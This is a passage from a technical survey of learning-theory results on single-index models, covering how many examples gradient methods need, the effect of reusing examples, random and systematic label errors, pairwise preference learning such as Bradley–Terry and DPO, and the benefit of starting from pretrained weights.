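With unrestricted statistical queries, a fast learner needs at least about d^(s/2) examples, the same lower bound as before with s in place of k. Damian and colleagues prove a second bound of the same order for methods based on low-degree polynomials. This bound extends to all fast algorithms if, as conjectured, such polynomials do as well as any of them. They also give an algorithm that matches the bound, except that it needs about d examples even when d^(s/2) is smaller. It transforms the labels, computes an average similar to the one for extreme smoothing, and refines the result in a few rounds.

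For s ≤ 2, a fast learner can succeed with a number of examples proportional to d. For s = 4 it needs d² examples, or about 17 million in 4,096 dimensions, although brute-force search would need only a multiple of 4,096. This gap appears to come from the problem itself rather than from SGD. When the labels contain no noise, however, algorithms based on lattice reduction can beat the bound by exploiting a periodic link function.

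### Using an example twice

Gradient descent can transform the labels without anyone choosing a transformation, provided it uses an example more than once. Consider a single unit that computes σ(w·x), where σ is the network's activation function. It takes two gradient steps of size η = c/d on the same example, with the correlation loss:

1. The first step adds ηyσ′(w·x)x to w. This moves w by only about c/√d.
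2. The move changes w·x for this example by ηyσ′(w·x)|x|². Since |x|² is about d, the change is about c·yσ′(w·x), which does not shrink as d grows.
3. The second step adds ηyσ′(w·x + c·yσ′(w·x))x. The label now appears inside σ′ as well as in front of it.

Writing σ′ for σ′(w·x), and likewise for the higher derivatives, the factor that multiplies ηx in the second step expands to

yσ′ + c·y²σ″σ′ + (c²/2)·y³σ‴(σ′)² + …

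The first term is the ordinary correlational one. The others contain powers of the label, and for z³ − 3z the cubed label has the linear component that the label itself lacks. The argument that gradient descent makes only correlational queries fails here, because w already depends on the label when the second step begins.

In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) credit this observation to Dandi and colleagues, who had shown earlier that year that two steps on the same batch of about d examples achieve weak recovery for certain link functions with k above 2. In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) extended the result to all polynomial links, taking two steps on each example, one example at a time. Weak recovery then takes on the order of d examples, or at most d(log d)² if the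 polynomial is even.

Lee and colleagues prove that a two-layer network reaches low prediction error with d examples, up to logarithmic factors, for any polynomial link, and with about dˢ⁻¹ for other links when s ≥ 3. The proof requires training the layers one after the other, giving each unit its own randomly chosen polynomial activation (with an added standard component for non-polynomial links), and moving only part of the way to the new weights after each pair of steps. Without these partial moves, the shrinkage from rescaling w could outweigh the signal.

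The following table compares the methods in 4,096 dimensions, leaving out constants and, except for d log d, logarithmic factors.

| Link function | k | s | One-pass SGD | Smoothed SGD | Each example twice | Best fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 17 million | 262,000 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 69 billion | 17 million | 34,000 | 4,096 |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 69 billion | 17 million | 69 billion | 17 million |

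The simulations use simpler settings than the proofs. Lee and colleagues trained a network of 1,024 units with the ReLU activation max(0, u) on labels from the cubic Hermite polynomial. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step, reached a low error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass SGD had not achieved weak recovery after more than d² examples. The comparison may overstate the gap, because both methods used a step size of 1/d, which is larger than the d^(−3/2) that suits one-pass SGD on this link. Arnaboldi and colleagues found the same contrast for the cubic and quartic Hermite polynomials, but none for links with information exponent 1 or 2.

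Their experiments with several hidden directions also show that two-valued labels can make the directions harder to learn. The product z₁z₂z₃ has an information exponent of 3, but using each example twice recovers all three directions from about d log d examples. If the label is only the sign of this product, the method no longer succeeds in near-linear time. Adding the easy term z₁² − 1 to the sign makes the other two directions learnable again, as in the staircases of Abbe and colleagues.

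For s ≥ 3, using each example twice still requires more examples than the best fast method. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap with a two-layer network that needs about d^(s/2) examples, or d if that is larger, for every s. The method combines a custom loss, an activation with no Hermite terms below degree s, and gradients averaged over many randomly perturbed copies of each unit. In a simulation with z²e^(−z²), the number of examples needed grows as d², as predicted. The method needs fewer examples but more computation. For s = 4 in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem requires roughly a billion perturbed copies of each unit at every step.

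### The learning rate decides which exponent applies

The powers of the label enter the second step with factors c, c² and so on, where c = ηd and η is the learning rate of the first step. If η is very small, these terms are too weak to matter. *From Information to Generative Exponent* shows when they dominate.

For z³ − 3z, the labels y, y² and y³ have information exponents 3, 2 and 1. If the activation lets all three terms through, they would need about d², d/c² and d/c⁴ examples respectively, and the smallest number applies. For c below 1, the squared label always beats the cubed one. It also beats the original label once c exceeds 1/√d, which means once η exceeds d^(−3/2). In 4,096 dimensions the results are:

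- Below η ≈ 1/262,000, the learner needs about 17 million examples, as in one-pass SGD.
- Between 1/262,000 and 1/4,096, halving the learning rate quadruples the number of examples.
- At η ≈ 1/4,096, the largest value the theorem allows, about 4,096 examples are enough.

A learner can also obtain a squared label without taking two steps on the same weights. The same paper introduces a method that uses each example to update the output layer, then uses the updated output weight to update w with the same example. For z³ − 3z, the transition between two regimes occurs when the output layer's learning rate reaches about 1/√d, and a simulation in 50 dimensions shows both regimes.

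Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, constantly reuses every example in a fixed dataset, yet the best upper bounds for it still depend on the information exponent. These results may also explain why, since reuse alone may not be enough if no single step noticeably changes the model's output on an example. The evidence is incomplete because gradient flow might do better than these upper bounds.

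### The whole dataset at every step

Link functions that are even have a generative exponent of at least 2, so transforming the labels cannot remove the logarithm from d log d. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) ask in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* whether repeated passes over the whole dataset can remove it.

For y = z² with the correlation loss on the sphere, the answer is no. Full-batch gradient flow then converges to the top eigenvector of the matrix

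A = (2/n) Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.

The population average of this matrix has eigenvalue 6 along the hidden direction and 2 in every other direction. But the largest of n labels is about 2 log n, and the example with that label contributes roughly 4d·log(n)/n along its own input. If n is below order d log d, this contribution exceeds 6, and the learner follows a few extreme examples instead of the hidden direction.

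Capping the link function at a constant M removes the problem. Full-batch gradient flow then achieves weak recovery from a number of examples proportional to d, while the lower bound for one-pass SGD remains d log d. Kovačević and colleagues also prove that ordinary full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss, without constraining the weights to a sphere, recovers the direction exactly from noiseless labels, in about log d steps if the starting weights are tiny. In simulations of the correlation loss, the required ratio n/d grew with d for the plain quadratic and stayed nearly constant for the capped one.

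The saving is modest, since log d is only about 8 when d = 4,096. The theorem also requires n to exceed a constant times M⁴d, which could easily be larger than d log d at that size. The result is mainly of theoretical interest because its advantage comes from the repeated passes themselves, whereas using each example twice is equivalent to one-pass SGD with a different loss.

### Choosing which inputs to label

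In *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026), the learner chooses each input before it receives the label, whereas the inputs so far have been random. It picks an input close to its current guess w, with a random perpendicular component, and then takes an ordinary SGD step. All inputs have length 1, but the label noise still has size 1, so the totals are not comparable with those in the table.

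For the link z³, this method needs about d³ labels, while methods that fix their inputs in advance need at least about d⁴. With fixed random inputs of length 1, the projection z stays near 1/√d no matter how much the learner has learned, and the label is almost entirely noise. An input close to the guess has a projection of about m, where the slope of the link is 3m², so the labels become more informative as the overlap grows.

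The information exponent does not explain this difference. Any increasing link has an exponent of 1, yet the number of examples needed varies greatly among increasing links because it depends on the slope at each overlap the learner passes through. The guarantee requires the link to be either increasing, or even and increasing for positive z, and to meet a condition on its slope or curvature. Rajaraman and Han construct a link that falls and then rises, for which their learner's overlap never exceeds 0.2 if it starts below 0.1 and the learner keeps its inputs close to its guess.

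### What ordinary fine-tuning could use

Ordinary fine-tuning goes through a dataset several times, so many other examples come between two uses of the same one. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect the implicit transformation to still occur, though they have not proved it. In high dimensions, the inputs are nearly perpendicular, so steps on other examples barely alter the change that the first visit made along x. The full-batch simulation by Lee and colleagues supports the idea, but it made 16,384 passes over the data, far more than a normal fine-tuning run.

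The learning rate also has to be large enough for one visit to noticeably change the model's output on that example. Averaging the gradient over a batch of B examples divides each example's contribution by B, so larger batches weaken the effect at a given learning rate.

Multi-epoch training can lower the exponent only if the labels take at least three values and the original exponent is above 1. A rating scale whose middle and extreme scores cancel, as in z³ − 3z, would qualify. Two-valued judgments would not, nor would an increasing link, because its exponent is already 1. For even links, multi-epoch training might remove a logarithmic factor, but the proof covers only a capped quadratic with real-valued labels.

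Smoothing could still help with two-valued labels when k ≥ 3, but unless the conjecture about minibatch noise is correct, it requires an explicit change to the loss. The method of Chen and colleagues requires a special loss, a special activation and far more computation. Choosing the inputs changes only how developers collect labels, not the loss or the optimiser. But developers choose texts, and they cannot place a text's vector wherever the theorem requires.

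## Theorems on wrong labels and pairwise judgments

The thresholds so far apply to labels that follow the link function, apart from mild random noise. Labels from people and from other models also contain mistakes. The effect of these mistakes depends less on how common they are than on whether they are related to the input.

### Random flips

Suppose that each label is +1 or −1, and that chance reverses it with probability η, whatever the input. The average label for a given input is then

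(1 − η)y + η(−y) = (1 − 2η)y.

The pull towards the hidden direction is proportional to this average, so wrong labels multiply it by 1 − 2η. Flipping a label changes the sign of the gradient on that example but not its length, so the sampling noise and the shrinkage from rescaling stay the same.

In the derivation for one-pass SGD, the largest safe step was proportional to the pull, and the progress per example was proportional to the step times the pull. At the largest safe step, progress therefore scales with the square of the pull, so the number of examples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)².

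| Flip rate η | Remaining pull | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Labels that match 10,000 correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 16,000 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 28,000 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 | 63,000 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 | 1 million |

Label flips multiply every Hermite coefficient above the constant by the same number. That number is zero only at η = 50%, where the labels carry no information. At any other η, the information exponent stays the same, and so does the power of d in the threshold.

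The two flip rates need not be equal. If labellers reject good answers with probability a and accept bad ones with probability b, the average label is (1 − a − b)y + (b − a). The added constant carries no information about the direction, and the factor becomes 1/(1 − a − b)². A strict labeller with a = 30% and b = 10% therefore requires as many examples as one who mislabels both good and bad answers 20% of the time.

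Adding independent noise of variance σ² to real-valued labels with a mean square of 1 leaves the pull unchanged but multiplies the squared length of a typical gradient by about 1 + σ². The number of examples needed grows by the same factor.

Noise does more harm to methods that transform the labels. Cubing the labels of z³ − 3z gave them a linear component of 324. Noise leaves that component unchanged, but the cubed label grows as σ³, so for large σ the number of examples grows as σ⁶ instead of σ². Symmetric links with a generative exponent of 2 have a related problem. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) defines another exponent, which separates the links that fast algorithms can still learn under large noise from those they cannot, even though the data contain enough information. The rule that noise only multiplies the number of examples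 needed is therefore safe for two-valued labels and an increasing link, but not for every link.

### Arbitrary errors

Agnostic learning makes no assumptions about the labels, so an adversary who knows the learner's method may choose them. The inputs are still Gaussian. The benchmark is OPT, the lowest average squared error that any direction achieves on these labels.

*Sample and Computationally Efficient Robust Learning of Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for a known link function whose error is at most C·OPT + ε, where C is a constant that does not depend on d. The algorithm needs about d^⌈k/2⌉ + d/ε labels. In 4,096 dimensions, the first term is 4,096 for k = 1 or 2, and 17 million for k = 3 or 4. Removing C is probably impractical. Even for the simple link max(0, z), there is strong evidence that achieving an error of OPT + ε takes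 time of order d raised to a power of 1/ε.

The algorithm first averages y times the degree-k Hermite polynomial of the whole input vector. For k = 1 this is the average of yx. For k = 2 it is the average of the matrix y(xxᵀ − I), whose top eigenvector lies close to the hidden direction. For larger k the average is an array with k indices, which the algorithm flattens into a matrix and treats in much the same way. The resulting estimate has an overlap with the hidden direction of at least 1/2, or 1 − 1/k for k ≥ 3. Gradient descent on the sphere then starts from this estimate and recovers the hidden direction.

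Gradient descent could not start from a random guess here, because wrong labels can shift the average gradient by about √OPT in any direction, while the pull toward the hidden direction is only about mᵏ⁻¹. With k = 3 and a random start in 4,096 dimensions, the pull is 1/4,096, and errors with an OPT of roughly one ten-millionth can cancel it. Smoothing the loss helps, but Wang and colleagues show that the smoothed pull is at most of order d^(−k/2), or 1/262,144, against errors of up to √OPT/512, so an OPT of about four millionths can still cancel it. For k = 1, the pull does not weaken near the equator, so a random start is no more vulnerable than any other.

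The constant C matters a lot in practice. The proof guarantees that gradient descent makes progress until the sine of the angle to the best-fitting direction falls to about 11√OPT. If the labels have a mean square of 1 and OPT is 0.0001, this angle is about 6 degrees. Once OPT exceeds 0.0085, the bound on the sine is above 1 and doesn't restrict the angle.

Suppose an answer is truly acceptable when w\*·x is positive, and a supervisor whose mistakes follow a pattern labels a share p of answers wrongly. The true direction w\* disagrees with a share p of the labels, so the best direction disagrees with at most p. A learner with a constant-factor guarantee then disagrees with at most Cp + ε of the labels, and with the truth on at most (C + 1)p + ε of the answers. More labels reduce only ε. Even with C = 10, if the supervisor is wrong 5% of the time, the learner's error bound against the truth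 is 55% + ε, which is no better than a coin toss.

The 2024 theorem does not cover this accept-or-reject rule because the rule jumps at zero. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) covers it, along with practically every other monotone link, and the learner need not know the link. Among examples with the same current score w·x, the method averages the label times the part of x perpendicular to w, rather than using the gradient of any loss. If the labels are correct, these averages all lie along the missing component of w\*, so an eigenvector calculation can find that component.

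The number of labels is about d² times a power of 1/ε. *Robustly Learning Single-Index Models via Alignment Sharpness* (Zarifis, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that only about d/ε² labels are enough if the link is increasing and its slope is bounded everywhere and stays above a positive constant for z > 0. A step function doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does a sigmoid, because it flattens out.

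All these guarantees treat every error as adversarial. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, those flips all count towards OPT, even though a learner can overcome them completely by averaging 2.8 times as many labels.

### Errors that point in another direction

A more typical supervisor applies a consistent rule that is slightly off. Suppose the supervisor accepts an answer when its vector has a positive projection on a direction 18 degrees away from w\*. The labels are then wrong on 18/180, or 10%, of inputs. A simple learner that averages yx shows how this compares with random flips at the same rate. The last three columns give the angle between its estimate and w\*:

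| Labels per dimension | Labels for d = 4,096 | No errors | 10% random flips | 10% wrong from a tilted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41,000 | 21.6° | 26.4° | 27.9° |
| 100 | 410,000 | 7.1° | 8.9° | 19.3° |
| 1,000 | 4.1 million | 2.3° | 2.8° | 18.1° |

With ten labels per dimension, it hardly matters whether the errors come from random flips or from the supervisor's tilted rule. With a thousand, random flips have almost no effect on the result, but a tilted rule still leaves the learner 18 degrees from the true direction, because more labels only bring it closer to the supervisor's direction.

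Held-out labels from the same supervisor make this hard to notice. In the last row, the learner trained on random flips is right about 98% of the time but agrees with only 89% of held-out labels, because 10% of those labels are also wrong. The learner trained on the tilted rule is right only 90% of the time but agrees with 99% of held-out labels, so anyone comparing the two by this agreement would choose the less accurate one.

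Labelling errors shift the average of yx by the average of e·x, where e is the given label minus the correct one. For random flips, this shift lies along w\* and only shortens the average. A labeller who also favours long answers adds a component along a "length" direction. If that direction is perpendicular to w\* and the added component is a fifth as large as the average's component along w\*, the learned direction is 11 degrees from w\*.

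Errors that depend on the input do not always do this damage. For example, people make more mistakes on close calls, where w\*·x is near zero. If the error rate depends only on w\*·x and stays below one half, the average label is still a function of w\*·x with the correct sign, so the link changes shape but the direction remains correct. The harm comes from errors that depend on other directions, which may well happen when a weaker model is the supervisor.

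### From ratings to comparisons

Developers often ask labellers which of two answers is better, since people find this easier than giving a score. The usual description of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Each answer has a reward r, and the probability that a labeller prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two items have equal rewards, each is preferred 50% of the time. The item with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. The judgments therefore include mistakes, mostly on pairs with similar rewards.

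Suppose the reward is linear, r = θ·φ, where φ is the vector representing an answer. The reward gap between answers A and B is then θ·(φ_A − φ_B), so each comparison is a labelled example from a single-index model. The input is the difference between the two vectors, the hidden direction is θ rescaled to length 1, and the link is logistic. Because the link is increasing, k = 1. As with single accept-or-reject labels, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to d, and training has no long plateau. The logistic loss is also convex in θ, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

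Suppose the differences are standard Gaussian vectors and θ has length 1. Labellers who follow the model then choose the lower-reward answer about a third of the time. The average of label times difference comes within 45 degrees of the hidden direction after about 5.9d comparisons, or 24,000 in 4,096 dimensions. If labellers always chose the better answer, about 6,400 comparisons would be enough. If about a third of the labels were wrong at random, it would take about 53,000. Mistakes on close calls do less harm because those pairs add little to the average along the hidden direction.

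A non-linear reward can break the argument. Take a quality z = w\*·φ of which an answer can have too much or too little, with r = −z². The gap between the rewards is

z_B² − z_A² = −(z_A − z_B)(z_A + z_B).

Whether a larger z counts for or against an answer depends on the sign of z_A + z_B, which is positive half the time. For any given difference between the vectors, the label averages exactly zero, so a linear reward model learns nothing, just as with single ratings. A model that applies a suitable non-linear function to each answer separately could learn the direction, but with an exponent of 2 and a plateau of order d log d.

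This case requires the ideal amount to equal the amount in the average answer. If the reward is −(z − a)² with a nonzero, it contains the linear term 2az, so k is 1 again, although the linear signal is weak when a is small. A reward that counts a quality only above some threshold also has a linear part. The corresponding function is ReLU, and *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* gives it an exponent of 1.

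### How many comparisons are enough

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the linear Bradley–Terry model with fixed answer vectors. They make no Gaussian assumption. The learner uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the θ that makes the observed choices most probable. Up to constants and a term for the confidence level, its typical error in predicting the reward gaps of the compared pairs is at most

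√(d / (γ²n)), with γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)),

where R is the largest reward that the assumptions allow. The number of comparisons is again proportional to d. But 1/γ² is about 26 for R = 1 and about 22,600 for R = 5. The reason is that the bound concerns the size of the gaps, not just the direction. When one answer is much better, nearly every labeller chooses it, and the choice reveals little about how much better it is. The same one-sided choices are very informative about direction.

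Labellers sometimes rank several answers at once, and the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting these pairs also converges to the right θ, but that fitting the whole ranking is more efficient when there are many labels.

An accurate reward model can still lead to bad behaviour. The same paper constructs a problem with four possible answers in which always choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons the learner has. Penalising answers that the data cover poorly gives a loss that falls as 1/√n. The error bound applies to the pairs that labellers saw, so a policy that maximises estimated reward can pick an answer whose reward the model has overestimated for lack of data.

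Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, and Kallus shows why a single-index model lies behind it. Suppose developers want the highest average reward without moving too far from a reference model, with the distance measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best policy π then gives each answer its reference probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

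r(A) = β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The prompt term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the probability that answer A wins depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. This holds as long as the family of models being trained contains the best policy.

DPO assumes that a logistic function links reward differences to preference probabilities. Kallus allows any increasing link and fits it along with the policy. With a linear reward and Gaussian inputs, the choice of link would not affect the direction, because the average of yx lies along w\* for every increasing link. A language model's log-ratios are not linear in a fixed vector, so a wrong link can distort the inferred rewards. Random flips alone make the logistic link wrong, because they keep every probability between η and 1 − η.

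The paper offers several ways to do without a known link. One estimates the link by regressing the choices on the current log-ratio differences, and errors in that estimate affect the policy only through their square. Another avoids the link by ranking pairs against other pairs. For simple families with v degrees of freedom, both methods have an error of about √(v log n/n), so the number of comparisons needed is again roughly proportional to the dimension. For a much richer family in the paper's comparison of the two, the error falls as n^(−1/4) for regression and n^(−1/12) for ranking, so halving it takes 16 and 4,096 times as many comparisons, respectively. These theorems assume that training finds the best fit, so they cannot show whether training stalls on a plateau.

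In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus used link functions that are flat in the middle, so that small reward gaps produce nearly random preferences. DPO did well when the link was logistic and got worse as the flat part widened, while the regression method was best throughout. In a small test on a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model, DPO weakened in the same way, but the ranking method was the most stable.

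Some label errors fit no single-index model, because the error rate may vary from pair to pair for many reasons. For linear rewards, Kallus points to an older estimator from econometrics that still finds the direction if most labellers would choose correctly on each pair. It minimises the share of choices it predicts wrongly. Its error falls only as n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times the data. Gradient descent also can't minimise that share directly, because it is a step function whose gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

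### Random flips in preference data

The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² also appears for pairwise comparisons. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) study a version of DPO adapted to random flips, with policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d parameters up to normalisation. If the starting model covers the relevant answers well, the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2η), where n is the number of comparisons. For a fixed shortfall, n is therefore proportional to d/(1 − 2η)².

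The usual training methods make no such adjustment. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, after a limited number of steps, as in real fine-tuning. Their inputs form two clusters on a sphere, one for each preferred response, and a parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are. With N examples, the test error stays exponentially small as long as the flip rate is below

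1/2 − (a constant) · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N).

Equivalently, N must grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²), up to logarithms. Unlike in the single-index model, the dimension d does not appear as a factor. The clusters in this setup become tighter as d grows, so the task is easier than finding a direction in a round Gaussian cloud.

The theorem also predicts that accuracy stays nearly flat at low flip rates if the clusters are well separated, then falls roughly in a straight line to 50% as η approaches one half. Im and Li found this pattern when they fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates for the behaviour whose positive and negative examples lay further apart in the model's vector space. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the examples further and was more robust to flipped labels, while a 3-billion-parameter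 model was less robust. The labels in this experiment were a choice between two fixed responses, which is simpler than judging free text.

They also analyse errors that follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, where mistakes are more common when the two options are close, and obtain the same result with an equivalent flip rate. Their theory does not cover errors that favour a wrong direction.

### When the learner memorises the errors

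All the factors above are based on the assumption that errors average out. They do in one-pass SGD, because it uses each example only once. Training for many passes over a fixed dataset repeats the same wrong labels, so the model can fit them individually.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses how wrong labels affect the training of a two-layer network. Each input consists of a signal, which is a fixed vector times the true label, and a patch of Gaussian noise unique to that example. The dimension is larger than the square of the number of examples, so the noise patches are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the network can use them to identify individual examples.

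Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns mainly the signal, because all correctly labelled examples push it the same way. By the end of this stage, it classifies every training example by its true class, including those with flipped labels. In the second stage, the loss on the correctly labelled examples is small, so the gradient comes increasingly from the flipped ones, and the network fits these through their noise patches. Once the training loss has converged, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two flip rates. This bound applies to test inputs that contain noise patches from the training set, which stand in for spurious features, so it probably overstates the error on entirely new inputs.

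The first stage justifies two common remedies, stopping training early and discarding the examples with the highest loss, which at that point are the mislabelled ones. Neither would help against a tilted rule, because a network can learn that rule as a signal.

Reusing examples may therefore help, but it also risks memorising wrong labels. This risk remains with two-valued labels, where reuse cannot lower the exponent.

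Label flips that change at every step have the opposite effect from flips fixed in the dataset. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar network with correct labels but a signal too weak for ordinary gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent memorises the noise patches, so its training loss falls nearly to zero while its test error stays at 24% or more. If the learner flips a small random share of the labels afresh at each step, the flips keep pushing the memorised part back, so it cannot keep growing, but the signal continues to grow because all examples share it. The test error then becomes very small, although the training loss never does. Reaching that point takes more steps than ordinary training needs to fit its data.

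## Theorems on starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode a good deal about text, so the learner's first guess may lie closer to the hidden direction than a random one. The doubling times for one-pass SGD show what this is worth. For k ≥ 3, the first doubling uses most of the examples, so a learner with a starting overlap m0 needs about

d · m0^(−2(k−2)).

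For a random start, m0 = 1/√d, and the formula gives the familiar dᵏ⁻¹. Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models*, prove the formula up to a factor of (log d)². Their proof closely follows that of Ben Arous and colleagues but uses a different starting point, which could come from training on a related task.

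### Effective dimension and the value of a head start

When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, d is the wrong count. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* replaces it with the effective dimension

D = (total variance of the inputs) / (variance along the hidden direction),

which equals d when all directions have the same variance. For k ≥ 3, the search then takes slightly more than D·m0^(−2(k−2)) examples. The overlap m0 is now the correlation between w·x and w\*·x.

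Suppose that 100 of the 4,096 directions, including the hidden one, have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.01. Then D is about 140, and a random start has a larger overlap, about 1/√140 or 0.085, because most of the variation in w·x comes from those 100 directions. For k = 3, gradient descent needs about 20,000 examples instead of 17 million, even without pretraining.

The theorem covers ordinary SGD, without constraining the weights to the sphere, for a single ReLU unit trained with the correlation loss, up to weak recovery. It requires the variance along the hidden direction to be comparable to the largest variance, so it doesn't cover a concept that contributes little variance to the vectors. In a simulation with the link z² − 1 and 1,000 dimensions, the variance along the hidden direction was seven times the variance along each other direction. This lowers D to about 144, and the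 learner made much faster progress than on inputs with equal variance in every direction.

The next table gives the cost for D = 4,096, leaving out constants. For k = 2 it uses D·log(1/m0²).

| Starting overlap m0 | Angle | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 (random start) | 89.1° | 4,096 | 34,000 | 17 million | 69 billion |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 4,096 | 19,000 | 410,000 | 41 million |
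| 0.5 | 60° | 4,096 | 5,700 | 16,000 | 66,000 |

For k = 3, turning the starting guess five degrees toward the hidden direction reduces the number of labels needed by about 98%. At an overlap of 0.5, there is no plateau, and the number of labels needed is of the same order as for the descent phase. For k = 1, which includes accept-or-reject labels with an increasing link, a better starting guess reduces the number by at most a constant factor.

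The learner gets the full reduction in examples only if it also takes larger steps, since the largest safe step is proportional to m0ᵏ⁻². If m0 = 0.1 and k = 3 but the learner keeps the step size that suits a random start, it needs about 2.6 million examples instead of 410,000.

### Pretraining as principal component analysis

Most pretraining data carry no labels for the later task. Jones-McCormick and colleagues represent pretraining by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. Their inputs have variance 1 in every direction except v, where the variance is 1 + λ. The learner estimates v from unlabelled inputs and starts SGD from that estimate. The cosine between v and the hidden direction is ρ. A large ρ means the most prominent difference between texts is related to the quality labellers judge.

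Estimating v takes relatively little data. By a standard result on random matrices, PCA cannot detect v until the number of unlabelled inputs exceeds d/λ². With λ = 1 and 10d inputs, its estimate has a cosine of about 0.9 with v. PCA does not determine the sign of v, so for some links the learner may have to try both signs.

If ρ is large enough that the average loss slopes down towards w\* all the way from v, SGD with this start recovers the hidden direction from any number of labelled examples that grows faster than d. How large ρ must be depends on the link and on λ.

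Without pretraining, the overlap stays near zero if the number of examples is much smaller than d². Jones-McCormick and colleagues prove this for a class of links with k ≥ 3 that includes every Hermite polynomial of degree 3 or more. In 4,096 dimensions, gradient descent needs somewhat more than 4,096 labels with pretraining and at least about 17 million from a random start. The gap could be wider, since the theorem gives only a lower bound for the random start.

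When ρ = 1, the inputs vary most along the hidden direction. A learner that starts below some fixed overlap with that direction then never recovers it, even with exponentially many examples, as long as its steps stay within a stated range. It also loses whatever overlap it had. This is their most surprising theorem, because one would expect such inputs to make learning easier.

The cause is the average of f(w·x)² in the squared loss, which no longer stays constant as it does for round inputs. Here w·x has variance 1 + λm², so turning towards w\* makes the predictions larger, and large predictions are costly while they are still mostly wrong. For z³ − 3z with λ = 0.5, the average loss near the equator works out to about

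constant + 9m² − 47m³.

The m² term pushes the guess back towards the equator until m exceeds about 0.13. Above that, the m³ term outweighs it and gradient descent moves the guess towards w\*.

Jones-McCormick and colleagues simulated this case in 1,000 dimensions, starting from an overlap of 0.1, just inside the trap. In a second simulation, with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.45, they compared random starts with PCA starts. Each run used 1.5 million examples, which should be enough for a random start on round inputs. They present both simulations as support for the theorems.

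### Removing the trap

The trap comes from the training method, so the case ρ = 1 does not show that some problems are unlearnable without pretraining. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, had already found the trap for a ReLU unit on the sphere with unlimited data. They remove it by dividing w·x by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does in ordinary networks, which makes the average squared prediction constant again. The correlation loss has no squared-prediction term, which helps explain why *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* finds no trap.

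Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also work out how strong and how well aligned the stretched direction must be to help. They study gradient flow on a fixed dataset, for which the guarantee on round inputs is dᵏ examples instead of dᵏ⁻¹. For k = 3 and d = 4,096, that is 69 billion. Now let one direction have about 64 times the variance of the others:

- If its cosine with the hidden direction is at least 1/8, a random start needs about 17 million examples.
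- As the cosine falls from 1/8 to 1/64, which is typical of an unrelated direction, this saving shrinks to nothing.
- If the learner starts along the stretched direction and the cosine is at least 1/8, it needs only about 4,096 examples.

These figures require preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix so that the stretched direction does not dominate. Without it, all the guarantees for the stretched inputs get worse by a factor of about 4,096, and the random start no longer gains anything.

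### A subspace learned from earlier tasks

Pretraining can also narrow the search without singling out a direction. Suppose the model has learned from earlier tasks that the hidden direction lies in an r-dimensional subspace. If the learner stays in that subspace, the problem is the same as the original with r in place of d. For d = 4,096, r = 64 and k = 3, one-pass SGD then needs about 4,096 examples instead of 17 million. If the learner starts at a random point in the subspace but can then move in all 4,096 dimensions, its starting overlap with the hidden direction is about 1/8, and it needs about 262,000 examples.

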